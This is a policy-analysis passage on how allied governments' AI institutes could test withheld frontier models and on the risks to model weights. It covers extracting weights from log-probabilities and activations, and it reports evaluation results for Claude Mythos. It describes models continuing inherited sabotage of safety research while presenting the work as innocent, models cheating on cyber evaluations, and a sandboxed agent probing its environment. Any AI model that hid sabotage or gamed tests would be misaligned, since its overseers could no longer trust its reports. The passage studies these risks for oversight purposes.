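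The number of people involved also grows. Seah and colleagues list 70 contributors from nine network members. Many of them only translated prompts or read transcripts and wouldn't need a login to the model. But a dangerous model's transcripts can contain working attack methods, so they need protection too.

The members also include a regulator, the AI Office, which was one of three members that ran models in the July 2025 hacking tests. If those models had been unreleased, a developer would have had to give its regulator direct access to help Britain and Australia. The developer could ask the network to leave out the AI Office, but it would then be sharing with selected members rather than the whole network.

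The institutes' resources also differ. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no public record of dedicated computing power. They also found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. Canada is rich, so a lack of money can't fully explain this, and the published reports don't indicate whether either country wanted a larger role.

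An American objection could also stop a network test of an American model, even if the other nine members had agreed to it. In September 2026, when the White House wanted to review new models before Britain did, the reason Stan quoted was "Because they're American companies". That reason applies equally to a request from Australia or Kenya, neither of which has Britain's record of testing alongside the Americans.

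Even two institutes have little time to test a model together before its release. The pilot took three institutes weeks of meetings, whereas a developer may give testers only a few days. Writing and translating tests in advance would help ten members a great deal, but they would still have to agree on what the results meant before the launch date.

### Sharing methods instead of models

Perhaps most allies don't need the model itself. Knowing how to test it and what the testers found may give them most of what they want at much less risk. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) advised the network to concentrate on work where collaboration achieves more than the institutes could separately, such as shared standards.

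The exercises partly support this. Singapore corrected a six-point error by comparing its code with that of two other institutes, and a free model was enough to reveal the error. France let Britain run a test that France had built for internal use. The members that ran Cybench in July 2025 used code written by CAISI, although the United States was absent.

But some methods don't carry over from an older model to a new one. For example, the two open-source models gained almost nothing from a larger token allowance, but in *International joint testing exercise*, the UK AI Security Institute warned that more capable models may be different and that too low a limit could hide what they can do. A model that is much better at hacking may well benefit from the extra tokens. Finding out requires testing that model with a higher limit, which only the developer and its invited testers can do before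 release.

Results in one language may also not hold in another. A British finding that a withheld model refuses to help with fraud in English is weak evidence about Kiswahili, and automated graders are least reliable in the languages Kenya would most need them for. In the third exercise, Kenya wrote ten tasks on phishing, impersonation and other fraud, and Singapore ran them. AISI could similarly run its allies' tests on a withheld model and send back the scores, so nobody else would need direct access. The developer's contract with AISI would have to allow this.

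Adan and colleagues would object that this leaves the ally dependent. The institutes that led the exercises also ran the models and wrote the scoring rules, so Kenya could contribute questions but had no documented means of repeating the test or deciding what counted as a failure. They propose giving participants direct access to models and letting each lead part of the work. That is reasonable for public models, but for an unreleased one it means more logins in more countries, which developers are trying to avoid. An ally would probably do better to accept the dependence than to wait for equal access.

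Even the sharing of results is unsettled: in February 2026 members listed what evaluators should and should not share as an open question. By July Canada's institute had proposed an answer, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. Under the proposal, evaluators would be as transparent as possible about their aims and methods but withhold test data on hacking and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, along with details of successful jailbreaks. This is sensible for anything the public will read, but it leaves out the details that an ally's cyber defenders would most want before a release. They would have to ask for those privately, from the developer or from an institute that had tested the model.

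## How foreign access could expose model weights, and what limits the risk

When a developer lets an allied institute test a withheld model, attackers can also try to reach the model through the institute's staff, passwords and computers. What they could get depends mostly on where the weights are. The institute might send queries to the developer's servers, examine the model's internals on those servers, or keep a copy of the weights in its own country.

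A model's weights take up far more data than the text it produces in testing. A trillion weights stored at one byte each fill one terabyte, which would need about 22 hours to cross a link that carries 100 megabits a second. Extensive testing might produce a billion tokens, or roughly four gigabytes of text at about four bytes a token. That text contains no weights and would cross the same link in under six minutes.

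### Queries to the developer's servers

An attacker would probably start by stealing a tester's login. Hurel and colleagues describe an earlier case in which thieves exploited a trusted partner's credentials. In August 2025, Google reported that the thieves had stolen access tokens from Drift, a chatbot made by the software firm Salesloft. They used the tokens to take large volumes of customer data from companies that had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts.

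An intruder who stole a tester's login could use the model until the login expired or somebody noticed. If the tester had access to a version without safety filters, the intruder could use that version to find software flaws. A break-in at the institute could also expose saved transcripts. But the developer's server sends back only the model's answers, so the intruder would still have to break into the developer's systems to get the weights. The login would be at most a starting point for that.

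A rival can use the model's answers to train another model to imitate it, a technique known as distillation. In 2025 OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled its models by querying them on a large scale, without any break-in. Distillation gives a rival less than copying the weights, which would provide the whole model at once, including abilities that nobody has tested. To distil a model, the rival needs a base model and computing power of their own, and the imitation may be poor at anything they didn't ask about.

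A short test also produces little output that a thief could use to train an imitation. At 1,000 tokens a second, running nonstop, a week of access produces about 600 million tokens, or 2.4 gigabytes of text. That might be enough to teach another model a narrow skill, but it is probably far too little to reproduce a frontier model's general ability. If the developer is about to sell access to the model, the thief gains only a few weeks' head start, because any customer can soon collect similar answers. The risk is greater when a model stays unreleased while an ally's cyber agency uses it every day for months.

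### Why probabilities leak more than text

Testers with grey-box access (AL2) may also see log-probabilities. The full list gives a score for every token the model could have picked at each step, while a written answer shows only the one it picked. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per score, each list takes 200,000 bytes, compared with about four for the token itself. A billion tokens of output would come with 200 terabytes of scores. The scores make distillation more efficient because the imitator learns how the model ranked all the alternatives.

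The scores even reveal some of the weights. In a standard language model, the last step multiplies a list of internal numbers, *h*, by a table of weights, *W*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. If *h* contains *d* numbers, then *W* has *d* columns, and every list of scores is a weighted sum of those same *d* columns. Anyone who collects somewhat more than *d* different lists can therefore calculate *d*, and then recover *W* up to an unknown mixing of its columns. (Log-probabilities differ from the raw scores only by one constant for each list, which barely complicates the calculation.)

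If *d* is 10,000, *W* holds a billion weights, or 0.1 per cent of the trillion. Nobody could run the model with those alone. Hurel and colleagues cite early extraction work by Nicholas Carlini and others, who partly reconstructed GPT-2's training data in a 2020 paper and had stolen part of a commercial language model by 2024. Those models are long out of date, but the algebra still works on any model with this kind of last step if it returns full lists of scores.

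Testers rarely need the full list of probabilities for every possible next token. To measure how likely a particular dangerous answer is, they need only the probability of each token in that answer. If the developer returns only those, an attacker would need about 100,000 queries to assemble a single full list. A rate limit would slow this down, and a log would make it easy to notice.

### Internals on the developer's servers

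Testers with white-box access (AL3) run their own analysis programs where the weights are stored. The weights file stays there, but numbers computed from it can leave, and anyone who collects enough of them effectively has the weights.

Much of a language model consists of steps that multiply a list of numbers by a table of weights. If an attacker with a tester's account can save the lists that go into and come out of one of these steps, they can work out the weights. When each input list has 10,000 numbers, 10,000 independent pairs of input and output lists are enough to solve for every weight in the table, apart from rounding errors. Each token the model reads supplies one pair, so a few long documents would provide enough. By repeating this for every table, the attacker could recover most of the model. Gradients are just as hard to export safely, because a full gradient has one number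 for each weight and is therefore about as large as the model.

The developer therefore has to control what leaves its servers as well as hide the file. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI companies, proposes a physical limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The limit is meant to prevent theft even if other defences fail. At one megabit a second, the terabyte in the example would take about 93 days to leave, while the four gigabytes of test output would take nine hours.

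A limit on how fast data can leave the developer's servers would hardly affect people testing the model through text, but it would slow down those studying its internals. A model with 100 layers of 10,000 numbers each, at two bytes a number, produces two megabytes of activations for every token. Sending the activations for one token at one megabit a second would take 16 seconds. Testers studying the internals would have to do their analysis on the developer's servers and take away only the results.

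Testers would also need permission for each program they run. Under the draft, only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature may run near the weights. An attacker could still combine several permitted operations to get data out, and Thiergart and colleagues report that current hardware has no mechanism to prevent this. Someone at the developer therefore has to check the tester's code for such combinations, which takes time out of a short test and reveals the tester's methods to the developer.

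Access that lets testers change the model creates a different danger, because an intruder could use it to plant a hidden fault or strip out the safety training. If the developer gives testers a separate copy on its own servers and deletes it afterwards, the change can't reach customers, but the intruder could still use the altered copy while the access lasted.

### Weights hosted abroad

If the institute keeps the weights, a thief can get them by breaking into the institute alone. Encrypting the stored file protects the weights if someone steals the disk, but ordinary hardware has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder who controls the machine can copy them then. A dishonest employee could also carry the weights out on a pocket-sized drive, which can hold a terabyte.

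Meta's experience with LLaMA in 2023 shows how final such a loss is. Meta gave the model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors and inadequate protection. A government institute with cleared staff would presumably be more careful, but it would be no better able than Meta to recall a leaked copy.

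Handing over the weights of closed frontier models is still mostly hypothetical. The companies refused Britain's request for weights in 2023. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) knew of no outside evaluator that had received an unencrypted copy of frontier weights in order to keep its test questions private. They add that people who get direct access to weights tend to have close ties to the developer, for instance as employees.

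### RUSI's ratings of the risks

In May 2026, RUSI published the most detailed public attempt to rate these risks, a paper by Hurel and colleagues. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts, including staff of frontier developers, evaluators and security specialists.

The Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to seven risks: model theft, capability reconstruction (learning enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model), model manipulation, jailbreaks, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that outlasts its authorised period. "High" means the attack would be significantly harder without that access, "medium" means the access helps meaningfully, and "low" means it helps only indirectly. Weaponisation, meaning the model's use to cause real harm, is treated as a possible outcome of the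 seven risks.

| Tester's access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Lingering access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Internals, read only | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Internals, with changes | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
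| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |

The "medium" rating for theft by query covers distillation, which Hurel and colleagues count as theft, so it doesn't mean that an ally's questions might extract the weights themselves. Reconstruction depends instead on know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes methods and design knowledge that can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. The detailed briefings that testers need at deeper levels of access can therefore help a rival even if the tester never has access to the weights.

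Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and the matrix doesn't include how long access lasts or whether the model is about to go on sale. Google, which supported the project, is a developer with an interest in who gets access and on what terms. More importantly for allies, the paper covers evaluation companies and independent researchers but excludes access by government regulators and law enforcement.

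Applying the matrix to AISI or the AI Office is therefore an inference. The technical part carries over well, since a login exposes the same data whoever holds it. The ratings for people and organisations are less certain. A state institute may have better-vetted staff than a small research firm, but foreign spies have more reason to target it, and its government has powers that no research firm has.

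### RAND's security levels

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The study identifies 38 ways to attack weights and estimates which attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations, could carry out each one. A summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, lists the scale's five levels, SL1 to SL5, and the measures recommended for each.

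Thiergart and colleagues define SL5, the top level, as protection that could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the world's most capable hacking institutions. They envision roughly 1,000 experts, years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their group, the SL5 Task Force, wants frontier companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029.

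That timetable implies that the leading developers had not reached SL5 by March 2026. Outsiders can't easily establish how far below it each developer stood, or what level any allied institute has reached. AISI has published some evidence about its own weak points. In April 2026 it reported that an AI agent inside one of its sandboxes (sealed test environments) had identified the institute by name, inferred who a human operator was and pieced together some of its research history. In July it described using frontier models to search its research platform for misconfigurations, and by October it had tightened its controls on internet access after a security incident. Specialists make mistakes too. OpenAI reported that a test environment at Irregular had been connected to the internet by mistake and that the model under test had exploited a real website.

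None of those reports describes stolen weights, and together they aren't enough to assign a security level. They suggest that an ally's most likely failures are ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong setting. An institute that only sends queries can make some of these mistakes without endangering the weights. It needs to protect its logins, questions and transcripts, but it can do that well without matching the developer's security. An institute that hosts the weights needs to be at least as secure as the developer, or thieves will target it instead.

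If developers reach SL5, remote testing will become harder. Thiergart and colleagues want the network that developers use to build such models and run them internally to have no outside connections. A tester in London could not log in to that network and would have to travel to it, unless the developer ran a copy of the model somewhere less secure, which would weaken its protection.

### What the safeguards cost the tester

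Most of the safeguards are familiar from other kinds of computer security. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) had already suggested giving outside researchers only the access their work requires. Hurel and colleagues recommend many of the measures below.

| Safeguard | What it limits | What it costs the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the developer's servers | Copying of weights | Little view of the internals; the developer can see the questions |
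| Testing on the developer's premises | Remote break-ins and unsupervised copying | Travel, borrowed equipment, and no safe place for secret questions |
| Secure enclaves | Each side's view of the other's secrets | Time for setting up and approving code |
| Named accounts | Shared and stolen logins | The developer learns which specialists are involved |
| Expiry dates | Forgotten logins | No way to recheck a late finding |
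| Rate limits | Bulk collection of outputs | Less chance of finding rare behaviour |
| Logging | Undetected misuse | Exposure of the questions |
| Contracts | Reuse of data and silence after a breach | Less freedom to share findings |

Rate limits that hinder a thief also hinder a careful tester, because both want a lot of output. If a model does something dangerous once in a million answers, a tester needs about three million answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. At 500 tokens each, that's 1.5 billion tokens. Generating them at 1,000 tokens a second would take more than 17 days, far longer than AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A sensible developer would raise the limit for a test agreed in advance and watch that account more closely.

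How to handle logs of testers' questions is harder to settle. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that keeping a model on the developer's servers protects the developer's secrets but not the tester's. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer could train a model to do well on the specific questions the developer has seen, a concern researchers also raised about Britain's first tests.

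Under Britain's early compromise, the developer kept no logs. A developer could instead record which account connected, when, and how much data it received, while the institute kept the text of the exchanges. The developer could then spot someone using a stolen login to extract gigabytes overnight. It would miss an intruder who asked a few well-chosen questions, so the institute would have to watch for such questions itself.

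Contracts can require a tester to destroy data, report breaches and refrain from collecting outputs for distillation. Hurel and colleagues also suggest that evaluators undergo a security assessment before they get access, and that they tell the developer about dangerous capabilities within a fixed number of hours. A research firm would probably accept both conditions, but a foreign ministry may not want an American company inspecting its computers, and a spy agency may not want to promise prompt disclosure. The ally's own cyber-defence agency could certify the institute's systems instead, if the developer were willing to accept its certification.

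### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. It could let an institute test a model with secret questions while the developer keeps the weights secret. Trask and colleagues describe the process roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates with which anyone can check that chip's signature.
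2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory.
3. The chip signs a digital fingerprint of the software that is running. The developer and the tester each compare this with the software they have agreed to trust, a check called attestation.
4. If the fingerprints match, the developer sends in the weights and the tester sends in the questions, both over encrypted links.
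5. The enclave runs the test once both sides have approved the code, releases the results to whoever they agreed should have them, and shuts down.

Secret code is difficult to approve. Trask and colleagues address this by letting each side black out parts of its program, as long as the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

In 2024, AISI staff worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, on an early trial using an NVIDIA H100, a chip used for AI. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's model and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for AISI's secret questions. Neither side therefore had a real secret at stake. With everyone on the same call, preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds to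 move the data and run the model. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the trial hid the dataset from Anthropic but not the code that fed it to the model. The trial also did not hide the model's architecture (the design of its layers).

By November 2026, Google had gone further and let Singapore's AI safety institute test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model, in an enclave. The institute used its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore, and did not have to give Google the questions or receive the model's weights. A separate test used questions that no model had processed before.

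Singapore still had to trust Google a good deal. The project could not rewrite all of Google's proprietary code in a form that outsiders could check, and outsiders could not rebuild the operating system to confirm what was in it. Google also supplied the cloud computers, and its services signed and verified the attestation. Trask and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and plan to work on them.

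The model was also small and two generations old. It ran on one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas the terabyte model in the example would need at least 13 such chips for its weights alone. Those chips would have to exchange data constantly, and according to the 2024 trial report, the timing could leak proprietary information. The next step is enclaves that span many chips, which a withheld frontier model would probably need.

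An enclave works better for a fixed set of questions than for an expert who changes approach after each answer, because both sides must approve changes to the code. NIST has an agreement with OpenMined to develop this kind of testing. That work may shorten the approvals.

### What crossing a border adds

An enclave's guarantee holds only if the cloud provider and the chip maker don't conspire against the user. A research firm can reasonably assume they won't, but a foreign state has to consider that Google, Microsoft, Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, and that the US government might compel them to cooperate. Britain may accept that risk because it already shares so much intelligence with the United States. Another ally might decide never to put its most sensitive questions, such as those about biological weapons, into the enclave.

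Moving the enclave to the ally's territory reverses the problem, because the ally then has physical access to the machine that holds the weights. The software lets either party host the enclave, as the 2024 trial report notes. But Thiergart and colleagues point out that the makers of commercial AI chips don't design these protections to withstand physical attacks, and an allied state has laboratories that could attempt them.

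A second legal system also applies. If the institute breaks its contract, the developer may have to sue a foreign government in that government's own courts. The ally's parliament and judges can demand documents that the developer expected to stay secret, and a later government could order the institute to keep material it had promised to destroy. US export rules may restrict even remote logins from abroad. If the weights stay in the United States, the developer can at least end access during a dispute, whereas it would depend on the British government to return a copy held in London, for example.

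The developer can't vet foreign staff the way it vets its own, but companies may worry about this more than they should. Thiergart and colleagues designed their vetting scheme to approximate government security clearances, and they doubt that private checks are enough for SL5. Cleared British officials may therefore be safer than some of the developer's employees. However, the developer has to rely on another government's judgment, and may never learn why that government cleared one person and rejected another.

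Each country that joins gives hostile spies another target. The ally's own spies could also be a risk, though this is more delicate to discuss. Hurel and colleagues name state-sponsored groups among the main threats of model theft, and an ally that fears losing access to American models has a motive to keep one. It could do so if the weights were stored on its soil, whereas query access alone would let it do little more than send a large number of questions.

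Test results are probably the easiest material to leak. Hurel and colleagues rate their risk of accidental exposure as high, and the results can include a working jailbreak or a list of unfixed flaws. Once both countries hold copies, officials in each decide who may read them and when to delete them. The developer can fix the flaws only if the institute reports them, and until they are fixed, a copy exposed in either country is equally useful to an attacker.

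## April to July 2026: which allied governments could test or use Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release publicly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Over a few weeks, the company had used it to find thousands of flaws that the software's makers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

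The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It found another in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. That flaw was 16 years old, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. In the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. The maintainers had fixed all of these flaws by the time of the announcement.

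Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. All eleven launch partners were American: Apple, the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chip makers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't name them or show whether any were foreign.

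Partners used the model through Anthropic's interface or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They did not need a copy of the weights, so the main risk was that someone would misuse a login. Anthropic wanted better filters before it widely released any model of this kind, and planned to try them first on a less dangerous model.

No foreign government was among the launch partners. Anthropic wrote that it was discussing the model's hacking abilities with American officials, and that the United States and its allies had to keep their lead in AI. It did not yet say how those allies might get access.

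### Why allies wanted access

Allies outside Glasswing still benefited from it, because when Linux's maintainers fix a flaw, servers in Tokyo and California get the same update. For many unfixed flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a description of the flaw. The hash doesn't reveal the description, but anyone can check that the two match once the description is published. Until then, an ally's cyber agency knew that software it probably used had serious flaws, but not what they were.

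A country also has to defend more than shared software. XBOW, a security company that tested Mythos Preview, found that access to a running system often matters more than access to its source code, because many weaknesses come from settings or from how sound components fit together. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* summarises these tests. A British hospital, or someone working for it, has to check its own systems for wrong settings, because Microsoft's engineers won't find them, however good their model is.

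For routine security work, allies without Mythos were probably less badly off than they seemed, and might not have needed it. XBOW reported that Mythos Preview missed 42 per cent fewer flaws than Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6. But it also reported that an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was on public sale, often did as well as Mythos Preview or better for less money if it had more time.

Access to use Mythos Preview was most valuable to an ally before criminals could get a similar model. In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, criminals could expect to be able to download a model like Mythos Preview sometime between August and November 2026.

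Access for testing met a different need, because some critics thought that Anthropic was exaggerating the danger for publicity.

### The British hacking tests

AISI tested Mythos Preview before its deployment and published the results in April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test.

In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's challenges have four levels of difficulty. It allowed up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on the two easier levels and 50 million on the two harder ones, and averaged the results of five attempts. At the expert level, the hardest, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time. No model had completed any expert task before April 2025.

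Each challenge tests a single skill, but a real intruder has to use dozens in sequence, so AISI also built simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates the 32-step attack on a company network mentioned earlier, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. It would take a skilled human about 20 hours. The testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network, so it did not have to break in from outside. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

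Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. At the prices Anthropic set for Glasswing partners once their free credits ran out, those tokens would cost between $2,500 (all input) and $12,500 (all output). Twenty hours of a human expert's time might well cost less, but someone with the model can run many attempts at once and doesn't have to find an expert willing to commit a crime.

The comparison with other models was somewhat uneven. Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also had ten attempts with the full allowance, but four other models had only five, and the two oldest, Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, stopped at 10 million tokens. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the test is much better evidence that the model can complete such an attack than of how often it would.

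Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, so an attacker willing to spend more would probably succeed more often than three times in ten. In the international network's July 2025 tests, by contrast, two open models gained almost nothing from a larger token allowance.

However, the network was an easy target. It lacked the active defenders and defensive tools that real networks often have, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system. But it got stuck among the ordinary computers there, so its failure is weak evidence that it can't attack such systems.

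In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. This is another reason for caution, because a model that finds a shortcut around the intended attack can get a score that overstates its hacking skill.

AISI advised British organisations to install updates, control who has access, configure systems securely and keep logs. This advice was quite ordinary, and AISI could give it to everyone without sharing the model.

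### Newer versions

After its April report, AISI received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The improvement on The Last Ones alone could be luck, since a gap that large would appear more than a third of the time if the two versions were equally good. The first completion of Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of progress.

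Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that the earlier version was internal and that Glasswing participants received the stronger one, which Epoch AI calls the April version. AISI's first report therefore described a weaker model than the one partners were using, and a minister who read only that report would have thought Mythos could not complete the industrial range. If partners had the stronger version from the launch, they had it before the British government's testers did. An ally negotiating access for testing should ask for the same version that customers will get.

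In the same round of tests, GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Within weeks, a publicly available model had matched the result that made Mythos Preview look exceptional in April.

AISI also estimates the length of hacking tasks that models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long human experts need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but AISI could not tell by how much because its tests were too easy. Only six of the tasks take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

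In June, Anthropic released a successor in two forms with the same weights. Fable 5, the public version, has filters against misuse in hacking and biology. Mythos 5 lacks these filters, and Anthropic released it only to vetted Glasswing partners. AISI tested early versions of Mythos 5 "at their discretion", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which includes the institute's conclusions. The table shows how often each model finished each range.

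| Range | Mythos Preview, first version | Mythos Preview, newer version | GPT-5.5 | Mythos 5, early versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (company network, undefended) | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Never | 3 of 10 | Never | Never |
| Doing Life (company network, basic defences) | Not reported | Never | Never | Never |

Doing Life, a new range, resembles The Last Ones, but every machine has anti-virus software, the network has no outdated protocols, and computers must sign their traffic so that nobody can tamper with it in transit. No model finished it, though the best attempts reached step 21 of 23. Mythos 5 reached that step more consistently than any other model. Basic defences alone may therefore not hold for long. The range still had nobody watching for intruders and responding to them.

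### What the British tests added to Anthropic's own

Anthropic's own hacking tests of Mythos 5 all concern individual flaws. In one, the model is given known crashes in the Firefox browser and must write an exploit that reads a secret and copies it elsewhere. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4 per cent of trials, compared with 70.8 per cent for Mythos Preview and 8.8 per cent for Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's most capable generally available model. AISI found the two Mythos models about equal across its tests, and Mythos 5 failed on the industrial range that Mythos Preview had completed. From the Firefox results alone, a reader would expect Mythos 5 to be the more dangerous intruder.

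The early versions that AISI tested may have been weaker than the finished model, or better exploits may not help much once an intruder has enough other ways to continue the attack. Either way, governments learned things about whole attacks and the value of basic defences that Anthropic's exploit scores did not show.

AISI also tested how Anthropic's models behave when they do safety research. AI companies increasingly use their own models for this work, and a model that secretly sabotaged it could make its successors less safe. In April, AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reported on pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, along with two older models. The tests used 297 scenarios in which a model works alone as a research agent inside an AI company. An automated grader and human reviewers checked the transcripts for sabotage.

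None of the models sabotaged the research unprompted. AISI then gave them a harder test, in which they had to take over work from a model that had already reasoned about sabotage and started to carry it out. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for Opus 4.6, 4 per cent for Sonnet 4.6 and zero for Opus 4.7. In 65 per cent of the cases where Mythos Preview continued and the record of earlier work included reasoning about sabotage, it presented its work as innocent while privately reasoning about sabotage. The figure was 5 to 8 per cent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and AISI did not know why.

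A model may never inherit such a record in practice, although AISI points out that it could when several models share a project. The unprompted test is closer to ordinary work, but all the models could reliably tell AISI's scenarios from real use when asked. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, so the clean result is weaker evidence than it looks. The finding about concealment is probably more useful to a government, because it gives a reason not to rely on a model's own account of its work.

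AISI needed to see the model's written reasoning for this comparison, but none of the results described here required access to the weights. Its view was also limited because it tested early versions of Mythos 5 and because, in May, its researchers still received no information about how the leading models were trained. They could not check, for example, whether the training had included exercises much like their own.

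### Access beyond Britain

Britain's access for testing is the easiest to confirm, because AISI and Anthropic have both published results from it. That access did not give AISI a lasting right to test new models. In September, Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). AISI's access also did not help a British bank that wanted to scan its own code with Mythos, because the bank would have needed access for use.

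Other countries may have tested the model too. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, draws on Politico's reporting to say that at first only "a few countries, including the UK" could run evaluations. This doesn't establish which other allies had access, and the count may include the United States. American agencies went beyond safety testing. According to Stanciuc, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were among those trying Mythos for both cyber defence and digital espionage, which would hardly reassure an ally without access.

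Japan's requests mostly concerned banks. In mid-June the head of the country's banking lobby warned that lenders might have to suspend cash machines and online banking if advanced AI became a serious threat, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan bank lobby warns of potential service disruptions due to AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026). Banks facing that risk could use a model that finds flaws before attackers do.

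Days earlier, on 12 June, Anthropic had disabled some access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with an American export-control directive, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026) reports. ABC Color's *Japón pide explicaciones a EE.UU. por restricciones de uso de la IA* (2026) reports that Satsuki Katayama, Japan's finance minister, asked the United States to explain the suspension. Her request shows that a close American ally learned about its access to these models after the decision and had to ask for the reason. It doesn't show that the Japanese government or any Japanese bank had been using Mythos 5. Fable 5 had gone on general release three days before the suspension, so Japan could lose access to that model even if nobody there had Mythos 5, which was restricted.

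*Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense* (Amari, 2026) reports that by August Japanese banks were working with Google and Anthropic to use frontier models for cyber defence. This access was for use rather than testing, and it went to private companies through commercial partnerships. "Frontier models" could mean Mythos 5 or models that anyone can buy, so the report does not confirm that Japan used Mythos.

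On 25 May AISI announced an agreement with the Australian AI Safety Institute to work together on good testing practice and share research findings. A joint statement with Germany on advanced AI safety and security followed on 30 June. Neither of AISI's summaries of these agreements mentions Mythos or access to any company's models. Australia might still learn a good deal about Mythos without testing it, if Anthropic allows AISI to share its findings.

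Outsiders can also review a developer's published reports without needing permission. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* aimed to assess how open and verifiable the reporting was, and the centre did not evaluate the models directly. Such a review can find gaps in a company's reporting, but it could not have produced AISI's finding that Mythos 5 was no better than its predecessor at attacking a whole network. That finding came from attempted attacks that used hundreds of millions of tokens.

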